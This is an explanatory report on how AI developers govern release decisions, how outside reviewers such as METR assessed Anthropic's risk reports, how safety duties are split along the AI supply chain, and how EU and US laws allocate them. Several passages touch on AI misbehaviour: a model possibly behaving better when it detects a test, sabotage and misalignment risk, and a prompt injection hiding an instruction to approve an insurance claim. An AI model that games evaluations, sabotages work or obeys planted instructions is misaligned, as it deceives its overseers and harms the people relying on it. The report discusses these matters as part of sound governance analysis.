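OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets these requirements. OpenAI gives oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Important changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

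The other roles are harder to match to people. The section on responsibility is less than a page long and names no executive as the owner of a risk. It refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework* for decisions about releases, in which the Safety Advisory Group fills part of the support role. For assurance, OpenAI mentions legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, but no internal audit office. OpenAI says it "may" also ask outside experts for advice.

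The Irish directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but it is much less clear that they could stop the parent company from training it or selling it in the United States. The framework does not describe them doing either.

The July 2026 merger also fits the Code's model awkwardly, because Saachi Jain's manager runs both safety and research. The support role is separate from research only if Jain, rather than her manager, counts as the executive who holds it.

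### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is more precise about who decides. The company's own specialists assess the dangers of its models and write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors.

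Read literally, this requires two approvals, so the officer could stop a release by withholding one. The procedure does not cover disagreements between the two, and a chief executive who can replace the officer would probably win. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", so the officer could also lead research. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had great technical knowledge and authority, but he would have been reviewing work that he helped to direct.

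The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when a decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The rule makes sense because the argument is tempting to every company in a race, and if they all accept it, the total danger can keep rising.

The policy also gives ordinary employees a role. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report, so a researcher who knows that a test went badly can see whether the report mentions it. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. The intercom experiment suggests that each reader of the report might expect someone else to object. Assigning named people particular chapters to check would reduce that risk.

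Critics are more worried about what the decision-makers have promised. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Calvin also objects that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as adopting strict filters against biological weapons and delaying a model called Mythos.

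Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. But they depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time. Under the current policy, a future chief executive could decide differently without breaking a promise to stop.

### Review councils at Google DeepMind

According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves releases of new models at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Products built on those models go through separate reviews, some by a central group of risk experts. An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements these reviews.

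Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company checks whether a new top model has certain dangerous abilities before its first public release. If the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, for example, Google must judge that its protections against misuse are good enough before releasing it. The protections do not have to meet that standard for further development or use inside the company, although separate rules cover theft of the model.

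Google also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. Its framework lists the protections on other companies' models among the ordinary considerations in deciding whether a release is acceptable. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' protections, the decision goes to its board and the trust.

Google DeepMind's framework allows limited, low-risk releases before the full assessment if "the appropriate governance function" agrees. That phrase could mean a senior council or a much less independent group. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this version's stricter security rules but called its new governance section thin. It also criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

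Outsiders cannot tell how often the forum refuses a release, because they see the models it approves in Google's products but may never learn of the ones it rejects.

### Microsoft's central office

Microsoft comes closest to a hub-and-spoke structure. Its Office of Responsible AI, part of the legal and public policy department, writes rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses of AI. Designated staff in the product groups help their colleagues apply the rules. Under Microsoft's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a highly capable model.

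Microsoft's central office has considerable influence over standards, but executives who also answer for the business make the final decision. In 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had kept this office but closed a separate ethics and society team that worked closely with product designers. Closing such a team can leave the rules in place but end the daily conversations that help designers see how the rules apply.

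In 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The case suggests that a product team could reach users without the board's approval, even though the board had a clear job. A technical lock that prevented a launch until the reviewers released it would have been harder to bypass.

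### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta went further towards embedding responsible AI staff in product teams. In November 2023, it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products, where Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI. This should have brought them closer to the engineers, but it also put them under managers whose main job was to ship products.

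NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said that people would still review new and complex issues. Automating routine assessments could give reviewers more time for difficult ones. But the AI system's decision would be based only on the product team's answers, so a change could pass with a danger that the team had not recognised and nobody else had looked for.

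Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to release the company's most capable models. The team can ask for more tests, require further protections or approve the release. Mark Zuckerberg is above the team. He is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board would find it hard to overrule him.

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, and xAI's successor is called SpaceXAI. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. This makes someone responsible for working on each danger but does not establish who can hold back a model when an owner objects. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, also runs SpaceX. xAI released Grok 4 to customers in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until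 the following month.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who is above them | Part in METR's early 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, usually told afterwards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Google's senior management | Yes |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Chief executive and board | No |
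| Meta | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No named office in the 2025 framework | Elon Musk | No |

The last column refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran this pilot to assess the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. OpenAI also took part.

### What METR found at Anthropic

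Anthropic's reports have received the most detailed public reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but thought several steps in the argument were weak. For example, it worried that the model might behave better when it detected a test.

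METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a review written after a release, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. The same argument would therefore have been weaker before the release, when it mattered most.

Anthropic's next major report, *Risk Report* (2026), covered its models as of July 2026. It argued that harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice, and monitoring would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining problems.

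Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

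A model too weak to do much damage won't cause a catastrophe even if its review process is poor, so the lack of a catastrophe is little evidence of how well Anthropic's structure works. As models improve, their weakness no longer limits the damage, and more depends on the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

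Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge the report's reasoning more easily than they could find omissions. Schuett says one reason to have internal auditors as well is that companies may hesitate to share sensitive information with outsiders.

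In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

The wider access led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had now met its threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

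The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a full external review when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. An outside reviewer who thinks the company has misjudged the threshold cannot ask for a full review, though the trust can.

Readers have to take part of METR's case on trust too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than a company's unsupported assurance, but other scientists cannot check METR's calculation.

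### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade AI developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. Anthropic did best on governance and accountability, which includes a company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers. The experts did not grade Microsoft.

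The experts worked mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A high grade therefore shows that a company has adopted and disclosed better rules, but a company that publishes little may be graded below its real practice. The grades also don't show whether a safety officer has stopped three models or never objected. Only a dated record of objections could show this, and such a record would also help outsiders judge OpenAI.

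## Who can see and change what along the AI supply chain

However a developer organises its release decisions, it shares the work of safety with its customers, and the two know different things and can change different things. Dividing that work sensibly requires asking who could notice each risk and who could act on it.

### Safety in the model and safety in its use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached, just as a colleague's email might. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote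 the email has no access to. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and someone else could add the misleading context. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the attacks arrive. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work no matter which model or person wrote the email.

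A deployer's choices can also change how safe a product is, even when the model stays the same. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email assistants under ten kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. One model let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt. Results would probably vary less among careful deployers, and a prompt that stops nearly all phishing may also stop genuine mail. But a developer that tested only the model could not have predicted which result a deployer would get.

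Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less absolute than their title. They were writing mainly about misuse, and they want developers to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil raised a risk they had left out, that a model might do something malicious without being asked. An insurer that rents such a model can limit what it has access to but cannot retrain it.

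The cost of refusing honest users explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that a share p of some kind of request is malicious, that answering a malicious request adds harm H, and that answering an honest one is worth B. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one email request in 100,000 is for phishing and leads to $1,000 of harm, the average request carries one cent of risk, and refusing to write emails would be absurd. But if one request in a million about making a virus more contagious is malicious, and answering it adds $1 billion of expected harm, the average request carries $1,000 of risk. A developer might reasonably refuse them all, even though nearly everyone who asks is a legitimate scientist.

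H includes only the harm that the model adds to what people could do without it. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that models gave bioterrorists little extra help, because the information was already online and the hard steps were in the laboratory. Their judgement was about the models of the time, and it becomes less reliable as models improve.

The two claims are about different risks. For ordinary abilities such as writing emails, the setting determines whether the output is harmful, so deployers and the people who defend email systems have most of the work of preventing harm. For a rare ability that someone could misuse to cause a catastrophe, the developer may be the only party able to limit it before anyone uses it.

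### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with. The insurer knows its developer and may know whose data centre runs the model, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data. The developer knows that the insurer is a customer, but may not know that the insurer also lets independent brokers use the assistant.

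Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how the model was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both, which makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". The chain can also change from one use to the next. In one of their examples, a video system that detects a face sends it to a second service for identification, which may alert a third. A company that doesn't know who might later ask it for an explanation also doesn't know what records to keep.

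Their argument is based on how these services are built and sold, not on measurements, and it seems too pessimistic about what a deployer can find out. An insurer can run its assistant on a thousand past claims and count the wrong refusals without knowing anything about the training data. Finding the cause is harder, because a wrong refusal could come from the model, an old document or the insurer's own instructions, and the developer's engineers might need to see the claim file to tell which.

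Some responses to harm don't require knowing the cause. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Aspen Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The insurer can switch off the assistant and pay for the kitchen floor on the day it learns of the mistake. To prevent another mistake, it has to know the cause so that it can decide whether to delete a document or complain to the developer.

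Developers could see more of the supply chain by asking customers what they are building, as banks check their clients, and by monitoring how people use their models. Cobbe and colleagues expect monitoring to reveal only another step or two of the chain. Unequal bargaining power is another obstacle. A large provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, so it can offer a standard contract that lets it change or withdraw the service.

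### Who supplies whom

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to document these links. They started with 36 organisations that provide AI models or closely related services, and searched Google for news of their deals in each month since November 2022. They then used an AI model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned ones, they had a map of 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. They checked 50 random entries by hand and found that 45 were right in every detail and one had a wrong detail. They could not check the sources for the other four.

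The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's share of all links between companies. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the chain | Companies | Links held by the best-connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
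| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

These figures count reported relationships, so a small pilot project can weigh as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think revenue figures would show more concentration. But their method could also exaggerate concentration, because a search for 36 organisations by name will find those organisations in a large share of the results. The general finding is easier to trust than the exact numbers, since a separate study of AI agents also found that nearly all relied on three families of models.

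The map also gives some idea of how far dependence extends. Counting only the supply of products and services, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. OpenAI has 311 direct links of this kind in total, so at least 541 of the 852 are customers of its customers. ByteDance, for example, uses OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft.

However, a two-step path on the map doesn't always mean that the last firm uses the first firm's models. The map links OpenAI to Google Cloud and Google Cloud to Adobe, but the source for the second link shows only that Adobe uses AI models from Google Cloud, which may not include OpenAI's. The 852 firms therefore probably include some that don't depend on OpenAI's models. The count also leaves out private deals, and because it stops at two steps, it doesn't show how long a typical chain is.

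If a few developers supply many products, a correction to one model can help thousands of firms that would never have found the fault themselves, but a mistake spreads just as widely. This is a good reason for developers to fix faults in their models, even when deployers could work around them.

### Hiring software from several vendors

Responsibility is harder to assign for faults that arise only when products are combined. In hiring, one vendor's program may read CVs, another's may rank candidates, and the employer may set the cut-off score. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that the combination can discriminate even if each part looks acceptable. They reviewed research and three laws on AI hiring tools but did not test any tools.

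Two hiring programs can each pass a discrimination test that they fail in combination. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, a hiring process needs justification if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the first program advances 90% of men and 78% of women, and the second then selects 50% of the remaining men and 43% of the remaining women. The women's rate is about 87% of the men's at the first stage and 86% at the second, so each program passes. Overall, the employer selects 45% of the men and 33.5% of the women. The women's rate is then about 75% of the men's, so the combined process fails.

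Neither vendor could discover this by testing its own product. The employer could if it knew the applicants' sex, but job sites such as LinkedIn may hold the data needed for an audit and have no duty to share it. Sharma and Molamohammadi say that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because cooperating vendors could let an auditor run the same applications through every stage. In practice, vendors often don't cooperate. Employers are legally liable for discrimination, but vendors tend to give them short summaries instead of detailed documentation.

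New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. A separate study of 116 audits found that missing demographic data and unclear methods were common. Uncooperative vendors may explain some of this, but employers may also have decided that the law did not cover them. It is unclear what counts as "the tool" when several programs work together, or whether an update to one of them requires a new audit.

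### What developers and deployers disclose

An insurer choosing an AI agent would want to know how its maker tested it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 safety entries, or 56%. More than half of all the gaps in the index were in the safety entries, which made up less than a fifth of it.

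Agents sold to businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat products. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had their own safety report. For the rest, a customer might find a report on the underlying model, but that report does not cover what happens once the model can open files or send messages.

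Knowledge of how HubSpot's Breeze agents work and are used is divided among companies. HubSpot supplies templates built on OpenAI's models, and a business fills in instructions and chooses which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every way a business will use the agent, while the business cannot inspect the model. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system but did not publish the methods or results. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the product for ChatGPT Agent, so it can coordinate safety measures across both.

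Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents, so a blank entry could mean that a company ran no test or that it kept the result private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 gave a substantive reply. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, so the index is a better guide to what a small deployer can find out than to what an insurer could learn by negotiating.

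The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of the underlying models out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though that edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose much more than most do and stay in business.

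Neither index covers the reports that NTIA wanted deployers to send to developers. Deployers have their own reasons not to report, such as protecting customers' privacy and avoiding lawsuits.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gives up most of its ability to see or change what happens next. It cannot recall copies, read users' requests or close an account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a notable advantage of closed models. Reviewing hundreds of requests from one account afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. In 2024, they added that developers had published little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

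The work then passes to whoever runs the model. This has some advantages for a large insurer, which can test the model on confidential claims, keep customers' letters on its own computers, and rely on the model not changing without its knowledge. But the insurer also has to check whether the developer has since discovered faults, watch for misuse, and perhaps retrain the model. A small broker with two IT staff could download the same model and do none of this, and the developer would not know.

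A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it and refuse to serve them, even if another company made it. SiliconFlow, for instance, offers customers an open model made by ByteDance. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, citing the cheapest-cost-avoider principle.

When a criminal runs the model on a private computer, no host is involved. The criminal is both deployer and user, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer's last chance to act is before publication, when it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do with its refusals removed, or decide not to publish it.

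Whether a developer should publish a model depends largely on how much the model adds to what people can already get. In 2024, a group that included Narayanan and Kapoor judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software flaws and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Developers need to repeat this comparison for each new generation of models.

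Defences outside the model still help, but people need time to build them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want testers to look for new abilities early enough to warn defenders. They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A developer that found one it could not remove would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

### Five risks in the insurer's assistant

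The table is for an insurer that rents a closed model. If the insurer ran a downloaded model instead, it would have to make or arrange nearly all the fixes itself. The fourth risk in the table is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI system in a document it will read. For example, someone could hide an instruction to approve the claim in a repair estimate.

| Risk | Who can detect it | Who can fix it | What they need to tell each other |
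|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses an exclusion that the insurer has dropped | Claims staff who know the current policy; customers who query a refusal | Insurer, by deleting the old document | Policy staff tell engineers which wording has changed; claims staff report wrong drafts |
| The model follows one of two conflicting documents and doesn't mention the other | Developer, in tests; insurer, in trials on past claims | Developer, through training; insurer can reduce it by removing conflicts | Developer warns of the tendency; insurer sends examples with personal details removed |
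| A model update makes wrong refusals more common | Insurer, by rerunning the same past claims | Developer, by correcting the model or keeping the old version available | Developer gives notice and describes the change; insurer reports results before and after |
| A document contains hidden instructions to approve a claim | Insurer, from its logs and files; developer, if it sees similar attacks on other customers | Both: developer trains the model to resist; insurer requires a person to approve payments | Developer shares known attacks; insurer reports new ones |
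| Someone uses the customer chat to get help with a biological weapon | Developer, by monitoring requests; insurer, from its chat logs | Developer, by limiting the ability; insurer, by blocking the user and unrelated topics | Developer alerts the insurer; insurer identifies the account and preserves the records |

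## How laws divide duties between developers, deployers and users

The insurer may be able to spot a wrong refusal, and the AI company may be able to correct the model behind it, but neither has to act unless a contract or a law requires it. Some laws bind only the largest developers, some give separate tasks to developers and deployers, and some only settle who pays after harm occurs. Several of these laws are so new that no company has had to obey them yet.

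| Law or framework | Who has the main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of software | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
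| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Starts 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary, launched January 2026 |

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. One company can be both. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on a model rented from an AI company is probably both the assistant's provider and its deployer, while the AI company is the model's provider.

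The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data, write instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and enough support. For example, an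 insurer that gives a claims handler sixty files a day would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

But these duties do not cover the kitchen floor case. In insurance, the high-risk category includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, exclude systems used solely for claims management from the category. The strictest rules therefore apply to software that prices a health policy but hardly at all to software that refuses a household claim, even though a wrong refusal can cost a customer thousands of euros.

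The high-risk duties have not started either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay came because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, possibly including ones that would make the system safer.

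The same amendments weakened a duty that does cover the insurer. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if an insurer buys a general office assistant from a software firm and starts using it to price health policies, the system becomes high-risk and the insurer replaces the software firm as its provider.

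The rule makes sense because the insurer chose the new use, but the insurer then has to document and test a system that another company built. The first provider must therefore supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the insurer access for testing. The 2026 amendments specified these three items and introduced fines for withholding them.

They also kept a large exception. The first provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the standard contract might be enough, and a provider with thousands of customers has a strong reason to include it.

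Another rule in the same article may reduce this problem. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. This rule has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. It exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so it appears to require written agreements even from developers who publish a model for anyone to download and never learn who uses it. No court has had to decide how this would work, and both rules take effect only when the other high-risk duties do.

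Retraining a general-purpose model rarely has the same effect. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and then only for the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original training. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, an insurer would need to use about 10²⁵ to retrain it before reaching that threshold. Teaching the model to read claims letters would take a tiny fraction of that, so the duties for the model would stay with its developer.

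### Duties for the largest developers

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Following the EU Code, with its four internal roles, is one way to show that they meet these duties.

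California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also report on each new model before releasing it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

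Neither law imposes duties on an insurer that rents a model. This suits catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it leaves out nearly all the harm the insurer's claims assistant could do.

An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 divides responsibility for a single harm between providers and deployers. It covers AI systems that create sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has no reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training, filters or a way to act on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such images on purpose.

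### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law gave developers and deployers of high-risk AI a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it was the first law in the United States to impose broad obligations on both groups. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect. The state replaced the law in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, although older civil rights laws still forbid discrimination.

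The replacement law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The developer must give the deployer documentation on the software's intended uses, training data, known limitations and proper human review, and must announce material updates. The deployer must tell people that it uses such software. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. That person can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review.

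Specific tasks are easier to carry out and check than a promise of reasonable care. In the simulated clinic, specific instructions helped the patients' agents. But a developer and a deployer could complete every task on Colorado's list and still make discriminatory decisions. NTIA recommended that deployers report faults back to developers, but the listed duties do not require this, so information flows mainly from developer to deployer.

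Holland & Knight point out that Colorado's law also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for another's discriminatory acts. A developer therefore cannot use its standard terms to pass the cost of its own discrimination to an insurer, though a contract might still make the insurer pay for other errors in the model.

### Who pays afterwards

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, is also liable, and so is a company that substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full sum from any of them. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that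 the defect exists.

These rules don't help the customer with the rotten kitchen floor, because the leak damaged the floor and the assistant caused only a financial loss, which the directive does not cover. If faulty AI software in a boiler had caused the leak, the customer could claim from the boiler's manufacturer and perhaps also from the AI model's developer.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial losses still depend on each country's law.

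In the United States, state law decides most claims over harm caused by AI. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, or argue that another company was more at fault.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 divide liability in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers for defective AI products, and would hold deployers liable mainly when they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, provided the developers publish how the tools work and where they fail. The professionals would remain responsible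 for checking the tools' answers. Either bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### One refused claim in three places

Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses the kitchen claim in Ireland, in Colorado after 1 January 2027, and in California. Colorado's law expressly covers decisions on insurance claims, but it exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other laws. The table assumes that the insurer is not exempt.

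| Party | Ireland (EU AI Act) | Colorado (SB 26-189) | California (SB 53 and AB 316) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Give the insurer documentation on the model's abilities and limits | If the law covers its model, document known limitations and announce material updates | Nothing under SB 53, because the harm is not catastrophic |
| Insurer | Support staff training on AI; make sure chat customers know they are dealing with AI | Give notice that it uses AI; explain the AI's role within 30 days; offer human review | Nothing before the refusal; in court, it cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
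| Claims handler | No separate duty | No separate duty, but may carry out the review | No separate duty |
| Customer's options | No right to a review of this refusal under the Act | Ask for a review; complain to the attorney general | Sue under ordinary law |

In all three places, the customer can also claim the money under the insurance contract, but one who trusts the refusal may never do so.

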